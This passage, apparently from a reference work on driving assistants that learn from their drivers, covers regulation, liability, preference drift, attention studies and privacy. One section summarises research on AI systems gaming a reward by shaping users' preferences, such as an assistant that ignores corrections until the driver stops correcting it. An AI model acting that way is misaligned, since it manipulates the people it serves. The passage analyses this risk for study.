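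This approach works better with a few understandable numbers than with a large learned vector. An embedding of 256 numbers has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of extremes, and nobody can tell from the numbers which combinations produce short gaps. Fine-tuning part of a network for each driver is even harder to test, because the retrained part has no natural range. The maker of such a system has to limit its output instead, with a separate check on the speed, gap and acceleration of every planned path. A place memory also stores too many numbers to test one by one, but the maker can test the rule that limits them, such as the maximum speed in a bend.

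### What approval covers after the sale

In countries that apply the UN rules, an authority approves a type of car before it goes on sale. UNECE requires the maker to list every quantity the assistant controls and the range of that control, and to explain how each input affects the car's behaviour. The main text has no provision for a car that learns from one driver, but this requirement suits the range-testing approach. If the maker declares the learning method and its full range, learning a preference within that range arguably changes nothing that the authority approved. Widening the range does change what was approved, and the maker has to notify the authority, which can ask for further tests or a new approval.

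UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets separate rules for software updates. According to itemis, a software company that advises carmakers, the maker must assess whether each update affects the existing approval. A new version of the learning method clearly needs this assessment. It is less clear whether a changed preference in one car counts as an update, since the maker sends nothing to the car. Requiring an assessment each time a driver corrects the car at a roundabout would make learning impossible, while exempting all learning would let a maker change its cars without any check. Declared bounds on what the system may learn avoid both problems, though an authority could take a stricter view.

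The UN rules are also expanding what assistants may do. In June 2026 the responsible committee adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the proposal, which covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from motorways and periods in which it doesn't prompt the driver to hold the wheel. Norway's representative worried that this brings assistants too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses rather than repairing faults in the last one, which doesn't answer the question about evidence. Under the change, a car that has learned from its driver to overtake more readily could do so without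 the driver's confirmation, which might have caught a mistake.

A further proposal from April 2026 would add safety management during operation and clarify how repeatable an algorithm without fixed rules must be, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A car that learns may behave differently in two identical tests because it learned something between them. Testers therefore need a way to load a chosen set of preferences and stop the car from changing it.

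Two international standards help makers build the safety case, though neither is a law. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a misread scene or foreseeable misuse. That analysis should cover a driver who teaches the car to tailgate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of machine learning in road vehicles, including the data it relies on. A maker that follows it should treat the driver's corrections as training data of doubtful quality and plan to monitor them after the sale.

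UNECE requires manufacturers to report at least once a year, and the reports must include the share of distance driven with a driver-set speed above the limit. If a car learns to speed by itself, that distance may not be counted because the driver didn't set the speed. Authorities should ask for the distance driven above the limit at learned speeds as a separate figure.

### The US inquiry and who is liable

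In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates afterwards. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as running red lights. The inquiry covers 2.9 million vehicles (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). It began with 58 reports involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and could lead to a recall (Carrier Management, 2025). EVmagz reported that the total later reached at least 80: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media.

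Several of the red-light crashes happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there, according to NHTSA's summary, which the Center for Auto Safety reproduces. A driver who brakes at that junction every day is correcting a fault that endangers everyone, rather than showing a preference for caution. The car should report the correction to the maker, because storing it only for that driver would leave other Teslas still running the light.

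Speeding can lead to an inquiry too. In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). The petition rests on three video links and concerns cars without a supervising driver. Even so, NHTSA would be unlikely to treat speeding in school zones as a mere driver preference if an assistant learned it.

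For now, the driver of a level 2 car is responsible for how it drives. UNECE says so explicitly, and Tesla has argued before regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene. The police who stopped a speeding Tesla in August also considered the driver responsible. The maker can still be liable for a defective product. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they judge whether it is defective.

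How much blame shifts will probably depend on what the driver knew and what the maker allowed. A driver who deliberately taught the car to keep a short gap has little excuse after a rear-end crash, but the maker has to explain why its bounds permitted that gap. If two accidental presses taught the car to ignore a speed camera, the driver may not know that the exception exists, and the maker's position is much weaker. It is weaker still if the person at the wheel is the driver's partner, who never taught the car anything.

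Without a record of which learned preferences were active before a crash and who taught them, nobody can tell whether the base system, the learning method or the driver caused the car's behaviour. Public records are already thin. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson question how much the public can learn from redacted federal filings, which show that a system was reportedly engaged but not that it caused the crash. Personalisation adds another unknown, so the maker should store the active settings with every crash recording.

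## How driver and assistant change each other over months

A driver gets used to the assistant while it is still learning from them. After half a year, the car can therefore have a setting that the driver would have refused on the first day, even if it has stayed within every bound its maker tested.

The better the car fits, the less the driver corrects it and the less new information it receives. The Porsche drivers intervened about once every 100 seconds. If a learning car removed all their voluntary interventions, they would intervene about once every four minutes. Among keen Tesla owners, serious interventions are already rare. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, analysed a website where owners report their drives, and found that 76 per cent of testers' records for version 14 of FSD contained no critical disengagement. (These are volunteers, and critical disengagements concern safety,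 so corrections of taste may be more common.)

A driver who makes fewer corrections may be content, but may also have given up correcting the car or be looking at a phone. If the system counts every lack of correction as approval, its confidence in its estimate of the driver's preferences will increase while the driver is checking it less.

### How a stored preference drifts

Suppose a driver starts with a time gap of 1.8 seconds and corrects the car whenever the gap differs by 0.2 seconds or more from what feels normal. Each month, a few hurried mornings shorten the stored gap by 0.1 seconds. The driver lets this pass, and the system takes the silence as approval. By the end of the month, the gap that feels normal has moved halfway towards the new one. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

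| Month | Stored gap | Gap that feels normal when the change comes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 s | 1.80 s | 0.100 s |
| 2 | 1.60 s | 1.75 s | 0.150 s |
| 3 | 1.50 s | 1.68 s | 0.175 s |
| 6 | 1.20 s | 1.40 s | 0.197 s |

The difference approaches 0.2 seconds but never reaches it, so the driver never objects. After six months the car follows at 1.2 seconds, which at 108 km/h is 36 metres instead of 54. If the car had switched to 1.2 seconds in the first month, the driver would have corrected it at once.

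In this model, the difference approaches the monthly change divided by the share of the difference that the driver gets used to each month, which here is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 seconds. A driver who gets used to only 30 per cent of the difference each month would notice it in the third month and push back. The limit of 0.05 seconds a week suggested earlier would not stop this drift, which is slower, and a hard bound would stop it only when the setting reached the bound.

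Field data on speeding are compatible with such a shift but don't prove it. In *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025) followed 24 drivers of Teslas and Cadillacs for a month each, over about 38,000 miles. When drivers used partial automation, they sped for significantly longer at a time than when driving by hand, and exceeded the limit by slightly more. But an assistant holds whatever speed the driver sets, so the longer spells may reflect steadier control rather than a change in how fast drivers like to go.

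### What field studies show about attention

The best evidence on attention comes from two studies, each a month long, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither study tested a personalised system, nor did Gershon and colleagues.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system, to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. Analysts reviewed the cabin video from motorway-type roads and noted when drivers handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did something similar. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project without a request from the researchers, who therefore split the drivers into three groups by version.

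| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Distracted driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B, after one update | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C, after both | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

In groups A and B, drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted by the end. But group B's figure of 24.7 per cent comes from only about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, and group A's rise could be chance. Group C, for which there is far more data, showed a high level of distraction from the start. These drivers had the most refined software, which might suggest that people supervise a better assistant less. However, the researchers had also recruited people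 for this group who drove more on motorways, and had stressed the system's benefits when training them.

The other study shows drivers learning how the car checks on them and how long they can ignore the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people who had never used partial automation during a month with Tesla's Autopilot. At that time, Autopilot checked attention only through small movements of the steering wheel. The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in a little over 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers responded to the reminders faster, but they looked away and took both hands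 off the wheel more often around the time of each one.

A maker that looked only at escalated warnings would have concluded that attention was improving.

Such a gap in monitoring can permit fatal crashes. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed two fatal crashes partly to overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise. In San Antonio, a driver who kept looking at the navigation screen hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. Brief glances at the road had reset Ford's timer for distraction warnings. The driver in the other crash was also drunk and speeding. The board wants Ford's monitoring to add up short distractions over a longer period.

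### Could a better fit make drivers safer?

Personalisation might instead improve supervision. If the car brakes where its driver expects, the driver can more easily recognise unusual braking as a possible fault. The driver also has fewer tiring corrections to make. AAA Foundation (2023) found a higher workload under level 2 automation than without it. Drivers also have less reason to switch off an assistant that suits them. In the Volvo study, the odds that a driver was using either cruise control or Pilot Assist were 10 per cent lower in the second half of the month.

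Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver steers a little, while others stop centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners, in which drivers whose system stays on were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations. A car that accepts corrections and learns from them might encourage the same involvement, although the survey recorded only what drivers said they would do.

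How much this helps depends on whether the assistant drives more safely than its driver would. For someone who follows at 1 second by hand, a learned gap of 1.4 seconds is an improvement. Keeping the assistant switched on is not a safety gain in itself. Mueller and colleagues warn against assuming that convenience systems prevent crashes as emergency braking does. Drivers can also become inattentive when the assistant relieves them of work. After six weeks of practice, drivers in the AAA Foundation's study paid less attention on undemanding roads, and the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) linked higher trust in automation to less monitoring.

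A direct test would repeat the trial described earlier, in which the car switches at random between the learned and base versions, but run for months and add a cabin camera. Some drivers should keep one version throughout, because daily switching would miss slow changes in habit. Until such a trial has been run, makers should assume that drivers pay less attention as the assistant fits them better, and should not relax the monitoring.

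### Rewards for not intervening

Tesla has given its drivers a reason not to intervene that is unrelated to how well the car drives. Tesla Oracle's article on FSD version 14.3.3 describes a display of the miles driven since the last intervention. In June 2026 Tesla added on-screen confetti at 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* (2026). One owner had reached 8,767 miles without intervening. Others lose their streak whenever they have to take over at a security gate or a drive-through.

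At the example driver's average of 50 km/h, 250 miles takes 8 hours and 5,000 miles takes 161 hours. A driver at mile 4,990 who dislikes how closely the car follows can brake and lose the miles accumulated over four months of commuting, or tolerate it for ten more miles. A system that learns from interventions would record tolerating it as approval. More seriously, the driver may hesitate to brake when braking is necessary.

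The rule for counting streaks may also push learning towards faster driving. According to Tesla Oracle, braking or taking the wheel ends a streak, but pressing the accelerator does so only if the driver is escaping a dangerous situation. If that is right, drivers who want to keep a streak have a reason not to correct the car when it goes too fast, but can still correct it when it goes too slowly. Nobody has published figures on how streaks change drivers' behaviour. Makers should not display streaks in a car that learns from interventions, but could reward attentive driving instead.

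### When the car or the driver changes

Software updates can make old corrections misleading. Roth found that version 14.3.2 of FSD brought back phantom braking, in which the car brakes for no reason, and that the next version improved. If an owner had pressed the accelerator each time, a car that learns from corrections would have learned to brake less at those places, and would have kept doing so after the fault was fixed. The system should therefore store the software version with every correction and give less weight to corrections of behaviour that an update has changed.

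The driver's expectations also need updating. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a profile that works well on familiar trips can mislead both the driver and the system once the car's abilities change. If the car has slowed for the same village for months and one day slows later, the driver may brake in alarm or, worse, wait for it to react. Several drivers in the simulator study disliked unexplained speeds, and a change after months of regular behaviour would probably startle drivers more. The car should announce such changes before the drive, when the driver can still take them in.

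Someone who borrows the car may expect an ordinary assistant and get one that follows 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead, so an unrecognised driver should get the base system. Mistaken expectations are harder to prevent when the owner drives another car. If their own car has learned to slow early for a certain roundabout, they may expect a hire car to do the same.

Drivers' preferences also change for good reasons. A new parent may suddenly want more distance. A driver who is ageing or ill may need more distance without noticing, and so may not correct the car.

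Gradually forgetting old corrections makes it easier for the assistant to follow such changes. In the earlier time-gap example, 20 corrections produced an estimate of 1.34 seconds. Suppose the driver now wants 2 seconds. If the old evidence keeps its full weight, it takes 22 new corrections to move the estimate halfway there, or 44 hours of driving at one correction every two hours. If the evidence loses half its weight every three months, then after six months it takes six corrections, or 12 hours. During those six months the estimate stays at 1.34 seconds and only becomes less certain, so a driver whose wishes haven't changed notices no difference. The drawback is that a few hurried mornings also move the estimate further. For a sudden change such as a new baby, a button that restores the base gap is faster than any learning.

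### When the assistant changes what the driver accepts

Interventions become rarer if the car comes to suit the driver, but also if the driver comes to put up with the car. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem for AI systems in general. They extend the usual model of decision-making, in which a system picks actions to maximise a fixed reward R, by adding θ (theta), which stands for the person's current wishes, beliefs and mood. Each action can change θ as well as the world. If the person judges every step as they feel at that moment, the total reward is

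R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + R(step 3, judged by θ₃) + …

In one example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The system loses 100 points by showing him the first one, but this turns Bob into a believer who values each further one at 100. Over three or more steps, converting Bob increases the system's total reward. The researchers who devised this example also prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If influencing the person leads to a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do it.

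Suppose a car's driving assistant is rewarded only for receiving fewer interventions. A system that responds to corrections still gets four a week, because traffic varies. One that ignores them gets ten a week for four weeks, after which the driver gives up and makes one a week. These numbers are illustrative, but two of the Porsche drivers described growing tired of correcting the car or finding it futile. Over 12 weeks, both systems receive 48 interventions. Over 26 weeks, the responsive system receives 104 and the unresponsive one 62, so the unresponsive system earns the higher reward.

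Most of the methods covered so far have no such incentive. A place memory or a Kalman filter moves a number towards what the driver just did, and doesn't plan ahead to reduce future corrections. The time gap in the earlier example drifted without any such planning. The incentive appears if a maker trains a driving network by reinforcement learning on intervention counts over months. It can also appear if the maker tests several versions on its fleet and keeps whichever gets the fewest interventions. The risk is still theoretical for cars, but the second practice is so natural that a maker could adopt it without noticing the problem.

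Judging versions over a shorter period helps in this example, since after four weeks the stubborn system has 40 interventions and the responsive one has 16. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can hide delayed harm, such as the gradual loss of trust caused by clickbait that initially gets more clicks. Similarly, a brisk car might please its driver for a week and then become tiring.

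Serving only the driver's original wishes also causes problems. A nervous new user may want a gap of 2.5 seconds in the first week and reasonably relax later, but the system would keep the longer gap. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only behaviour that the person would prefer to having no system, under every set of wishes they might come to have. Smoother braking could pass this test. The drift to 1.2 seconds would fail if the driver would initially have preferred no assistant to one that follows so closely.

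Later work focuses on how much a system should be allowed to influence its users' preferences, rather than on whose wishes it should serve. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems inevitably shape preferences, and propose limits on how far and how fast they may do so compared with a baseline. They also separate momentary wants from longer-term commitments, a distinction that fits an impatient parent who wants to be a careful driver. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to mean that a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences. Tesla would be doing this if it rewarded drivers for not intervening and then treated the lack of interventions as a preference.

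A baseline for measuring how an assistant changes its user's preferences is easier to find for a car than for a chatbot. The maker can freeze the settings for a random group of customers and compare changes in their preferences with those of other customers. It can also observe how each driver follows other cars when driving manually, though months of assistance may alter that too. Some influence is good. If a tailgater gets used to a 2-second gap and comes to like it, both the tailgater and the drivers ahead benefit.

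### Checks over months

A drift alarm should compare each setting with the last value the driver explicitly confirmed, because comparing it with last week's value would miss every step in the example. With a threshold of 0.3 seconds, the alarm would go off in the third month, when the gap reaches 1.5 seconds. Once parked, the car could show both gaps as distances at 108 km/h, 45 and 54 metres, and prompt the driver to choose one. If the driver doesn't answer, the car should return to the longer gap.

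Asking drivers again at intervals also catches changes too small to trigger an alarm, but they may just confirm what they are used to. A better test is to tell the driver that the car will return to the original gap for a few days. A driver who prefers the shorter gap will shorten it again, while one who had only put up with it will probably leave the original setting alone. This test should only be used to lengthen the gap, since a car shouldn't shorten it to see whether the driver objects.

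The driver should be able to see each learned setting with its date and the corrections behind it, and change or delete the setting. Many drivers won't check these settings, so the system also shouldn't treat a lack of correction as approval when the cabin camera shows the driver looking away. If the driver intervenes less often while taking longer glances away from the road, the system should stop treating a lack of correction as approval altogether and make its attention warnings stricter.

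Some drift is visible only across the fleet. If the average learned gap shrinks from 1.6 to 1.4 seconds in a year while drivers with frozen settings still want the same gap as before, the learning method is probably causing the change, even if no single car has set off an alarm. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* also recommends comparing a long memory with one that holds only recent history and with no memory. If the recent history predicts a driver's corrections just as well as the long memory, the maker can delete the older history.

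## What driving data reveal, and how to learn from them privately

A car that learns from corrections has to record what the driver did, where and when. After 40 hours, the example driver's car has recorded 80 trips between the same two places. Anyone who reads that record can work out where the driver lives and works, and when the house is usually empty. Some improvements suggested earlier, such as storing the day of the week or checking for passengers, would help the car learn but also make the record more revealing.

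| What the car records | Why a learning assistant wants it | What someone else could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pedals and steering | To detect corrections | Who is driving, haste, perhaps failing health |
| Positions | To store corrections by place | Home, workplace, place of worship, children's school |
| Times | To tell a habit from a hurried morning | Working hours, nights away from home |
| Seat sensors | To treat family trips separately | Who travels with whom |
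| Cabin camera | To check that the driver is watching the road | Identity, tiredness, passengers |
| Voice | To take spoken requests | Identity, mood, anything people say in the car |

Health is the least certain of these inferences. If someone brakes later than they did a year ago, the cause could be illness, but it could also be a new route to work.

### Recognising a driver and retracing a route

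*Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues, 2016) showed that drivers can be identified from how they use the pedals. Fifteen people drove the same car through manoeuvres in a car park and around a 50-mile loop in Seattle. The researchers recorded signals from the car's internal network and trained classifiers to tell the drivers apart two at a time. With all the sensors, and 90 per cent of each person's driving as training data, the classifiers identified every driver correctly. Less than 8 minutes of training data was enough for high accuracy, and with more data the brake pedal alone was nearly as good.

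Identifying one driver among 15 is much easier than identifying one in a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a method wrongly matches one stranger in a hundred. It will rarely confuse the two drivers in a household, but in a fleet of a million it will produce about 10,000 false matches. The method therefore works best for telling which family member was driving.

Deleting the coordinates doesn't hide the route either. In *Elastic Pathing* (2014), Gao, Firner and colleagues recovered destinations from a car's speed over time and the trip's starting point, which an insurer often knows because it has the customer's address. Their algorithm calculates the distance driven from the speed data, then looks for routes on a road map where the car's stops and slow stretches coincide with junctions and turns, stretching or shrinking the distances slightly to improve the match. It came within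 500 metres of the true destination on 24 per cent of 254 trips in New Jersey and 26 per cent of 691 trips in Seattle. That is unreliable for a single trip, but a commuter who repeats the trip 40 times gives the algorithm many chances to find a destination that recurs.

Recent work has tried to make such tests more realistic. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) criticises existing public datasets for using artificial fixed routes, sampling too slowly and recording decoded diagnostic values instead of the car's raw signals. It adds recordings of 16 drivers in four cars, in daily use as well as on a fixed route. It also describes live road trials in which an ordinary car checked who was driving, to protect against theft.

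Before publishing the DriveDNA recordings, Wang and colleagues removed GPS coordinates and vehicle identification numbers and replaced the drivers' identifiers with scrambled codes. They released the raw video only under an agreement, with faces and number plates blurred. Nobody can look up a driver directly in the public data. But their network can often recognise a new driver from five minutes of driving, so someone who already has a recording of a person could search the data for that person's other drives.

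### Why the preference model is personal data

A maker can't solve the privacy problem by deleting the recordings and keeping only what the car has learned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, counts data on driving style as personal data in *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). This holds even if the data include no name and several people use the car, because someone can link the data to a person through other files, especially by the vehicle identification number.

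A place memory is the most obvious example of revealing data. The example driver's 20 or so stored places trace the commute in both directions, and a parking memory records the home's location to within a few metres. Even a few numbers can identify someone. If each of the eight behaviours in the first table of this reference had five distinguishable levels, there would be 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Drivers cluster around the common ones, but an unusual driver could be the only match in a large fleet.

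Some learned preferences are also evidence of an offence. A stored speed above the limit shows that the driver repeatedly broke the law at that place. A list of speed cameras where the car no longer slows down might show the same thing.

### Four designs, by what leaves the car

| Design | What leaves the car | Remaining attacks | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the car | Nothing | Searching or hacking the car itself | The prior can't improve with use |
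| Cloud training | Recordings of trips and corrections | Theft, sale or seizure of the whole collection | None |
| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model | Working backwards from a change to the data | Usually small, larger if drivers differ widely |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | Changes of limited size, hidden by noise | Inferences about groups of drivers | Tiny for a few numbers, large for a big network |

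If all data and processing stay in the car, the software detects a voluntary correction, updates the stored number or place, and deletes the recording. The place memory and the Kalman filter described earlier can both work this way. The maker can still ship a prior with the software, but can't use customers' driving to improve it.

The prior matters mainly at the start. In the earlier time-gap example, the SD after one correction was 0.31 seconds with the prior and would be 0.50 without it. After 20 corrections, the SDs are 0.108 and 0.112 seconds. With in-car learning, a driver therefore loses very little accuracy after the first few hours, as long as the car learns only a few numbers. The larger drawback is that the maker can't see patterns across the fleet, such as a dangerous junction or a slow drift towards shorter gaps.

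Cloud training sends the driver's recordings to a server. Zhao and colleagues' cruise control, for example, uploads records of manual driving and takeovers and downloads the driver's table of following gaps. Since the cloud has far more computing power and storage than a car, it can keep separate models of one driver for different weather or traffic. Encryption protects the recordings in transit, but the server has to decrypt them for training. The driver's privacy then depends on the maker's staff, security and business plans.

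Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the recordings. McMahan, Moore and colleagues described the standard version in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017):

1. The server sends the current model to a selection of cars.
2. Each car trains the model on its own data.
3. Each car returns only the change in the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to cars with more data, and adds the result to the model.
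5. It repeats this with other cars.

The change a car sends back can still reveal how its driver drives. Suppose the shared model is a single time gap of 1.8 seconds, and each car moves it a tenth of the way towards its driver's own gap. If a car returns −0.05, the server can divide by 0.1 to get −0.5 and work out that this driver follows at 1.3 seconds. Large networks leak data in a similar way. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images almost exactly from the changes those images caused.

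Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual changes. Two cars agree on a secret random number, say 7, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts. If their changes are −0.05 and +0.02, the server receives 6.95 and −6.98. Neither number reveals a car's change, but their sum is the correct −0.03. With thousands of cars, the server learns only the total. But the server can no longer spot a tampered car that sends false changes.

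Federated learning doesn't personalise the model by itself, since every car gets the same one back. Weighting drivers by how much data they contribute can also make the model less representative, because with data as uneven as DriveDNA's, a few frequent drivers would dominate the average. A manufacturer can cap each driver's weight and keep a small personal part of the model in the car.

Two driving studies used personalised versions of federated learning. Yuan, Su and Wang (2023), in *Federated Transfer-Ordered-Personalized Learning for Driver Monitoring Application*, trained a model to recognise what drivers are doing, and reached 92.3 and 96.0 per cent accuracy on the test drivers of two datasets. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FedPAW*, had the server send each car its own mixture of the cars' models. In a simulator, this reduced the average error in predicting a car's speed by 0.8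 per cent compared with eleven other methods. The first result suggests that monitoring can work without a central store of cabin video. Neither study tested whether drivers like how a car drives, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a learning assistant would lose with this approach. Zhao and colleagues also suggested federated learning for groups of similar drivers, but did not test it.

### Adding noise to an average and to one driver's value

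Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The limit depends on a privacy parameter, ε (epsilon). Take two sets of data, A and B, that differ only in one driver's value. For every possible result,

P(result from A) ≤ e^ε × P(result from B)

When ε is 1, changing that driver's data makes no result more than 2.72 times as likely. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that the driver follows other cars closely could become at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the result.

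The simplest way to achieve this is to add Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. Its scale, which is also its average size, is

scale = the most that one driver can change the result / ε

As an illustration, suppose all time gaps lie between 1 and 3 seconds, and ε is 1. One driver's value can change by up to 2 seconds, but this changes the average of 10,000 drivers by at most 2/10,000 of a second.

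| Published number | Noise scale | Distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 10,000 drivers | 0.0002 s | 6 millimetres |
| Average of 20 drivers | 0.1 s | 3 metres |
| One driver's own value | 2 s | 60 metres |

The noise on the large average is harmless. If the drivers' gaps have an SD of 0.4 seconds, the choice of which 10,000 drivers to include already shifts the average by about 0.004 seconds. But noise with a scale of 2 seconds makes a single driver's value useless. If a driver wants a gap of 1.3 seconds, the noisy value would fall outside the range of 1 to 3 seconds 64 per cent of the time. The maker should therefore share the prior and keep each driver's own value in the car.

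Drivers who don't trust the maker to add the noise can have their cars add it before sending anything. Each value that arrives is too noisy to be useful by itself, but most of the noise cancels out in the average. With 10,000 drivers, the remaining error has an SD of 0.028 seconds, or less than a metre at 108 km/h. That is 100 times the error with a trusted server, but accurate enough for a prior.

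Repeated publication weakens the privacy protection. If the maker publishes an updated average every week for a year with ε at 1 each time, the total ε is 52, which guarantees almost nothing. To keep the yearly total at 1, each update needs 52 times as much noise. For the average of 10,000 drivers, the noise would then have a scale of 0.01 seconds, which is still small.

Averages for individual places are harder to learn privately, because few drivers pass most places. Suppose the maker wants the average preferred speed at each roundabout, where preferences range from 20 to 50 km/h, and each driver contributes data on 20 roundabouts. To protect everything a driver contributes, the maker has to divide ε among the 20. If the number of drivers at each roundabout is public, the scale of the noise is 600 km/h divided by that number, which is 0.6 km/h for 1,000 drivers and 120 km/h for five. The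 maker can therefore find map errors this way only on busy roads.

For a neural network, each car limits the length of its change to a maximum C, and the server adds noise in proportion to C. The noise goes into every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If the noise on each parameter has an SD of C and the server then averages over 10,000 cars, the total length of the noise is 0.0003 C for a model with eight parameters and 0.32 C for one with 10 million. The average change is at most C long, and usually much shorter because the cars' changes partly cancel out. The noise could therefore obscure what the large network is supposed to learn.

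The limit on length also makes the shared model adapt least to unusual drivers, whom it fits worst, because the car shrinks their large changes the most. If a driver's change is five times the maximum length, the car shrinks it to a fifth of its length.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If published data show that owners of one sports model follow the car ahead by 1.2 seconds on average, an insurer can charge all of them more without having data on any individual.

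### How General Motors sold driving data

General Motors (GM) told drivers that its Smart Driver programme would help them drive more safely. GM enrolled nearly 10.3 million drivers between 2016 and 2024, according to Hunton's *General Motors Settles Multistate Driver Privacy Claims* (2026). It sold their data to brokers, who resold the data to insurers, and some drivers' premiums rose.

Many drivers were enrolled without knowingly agreeing. The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon wins $10M in driver data case* (2026) reports that most joined at the dealership, through a single sign-up that also covered GM's connected service, OnStar. Sales staff earned bonuses for enrolments, and some allegedly accepted the terms for customers. The OnStar app also incorrectly showed more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they were not enrolled. GM later removed these drivers without telling them, but left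 their data with the brokers and insurers.

National Law Review's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers' Data* (2026) reports that, according to the states' complaint, GM collected the car's position every three seconds throughout each trip, along with a trip identifier that could link the positions into a complete route. At that rate, the example driver's 40 hours would produce 48,000 positions about 42 metres apart.

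On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. The payment is about $21 per enrolled driver, while GM earned about $2 per driver from the sales. None of the settlement compensates the drivers, but private lawsuits are pending in a federal court in Georgia.

California had settled separately with GM in May for $12.75 million, in the state's first case on data minimisation, the principle that a company should keep only the data it needs. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) alleges that GM kept driving data long after OnStar needed it, and then sold it. Californians' premiums probably didn't rise, because insurers there aren't allowed to use driving data to set rates.

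Texas, which is not among the settling states, sued GM on its own in 2024 (Motor1, *GM Allegedly Sold Your Driving Data*) and the insurer Allstate in January 2025. Hunton's *Texas AG Sues Allstate for Violations of Texas Privacy Law* (2025) reports the allegation that Allstate paid app developers to include tracking software and collected location data from over 45 million people. The Allstate case was still running in November 2026, when an appeals court ruled on a dispute over witness questioning (Patti, 2026, *Allstate May Depose Texas In Driving Data Dispute, Panel Says*). If the allegations are true, keeping a car's data private doesn't help a driver whose phone sends out the same trip data.

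### What the American orders mean for a learning car

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has issued the most detailed rules, but they bind only GM. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM from giving driver data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Most of the order's other requirements last 20 years, according to the FTC's announcement.

The order covers precise locations and a list of events that can be linked to a person, such as hard braking, fast driving and late-night trips. It also covers data that an algorithm derives from these. It would clearly cover a place memory stored in GM's cloud, but if the memory never leaves the car, GM can argue that it hasn't collected anything. The order might not cover a learned time gap, because following distance isn't on the list, though it would interest an insurer at least as much as late-night driving.

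For data that the order covers, GM needs the driver's express consent, and each unrelated feature needs a separate consent, so agreeing to a parking memory does not cover an insurance score. GM also may not penalize a driver for refusing by making a product worse, unless the feature technically needs the data. So if a car can learn a driver's preferences without uploading them, GM would have to offer that learning to drivers who refuse the upload.

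The order has a large exception that lets GM use driver data without consent for research and product development, as long as it does not use them for marketing and gives other companies only de-identified data. GM could train a shared driving model on customers' corrections under this exception. It would still have to collect no more data than it reasonably needs and publish when it will delete each type.

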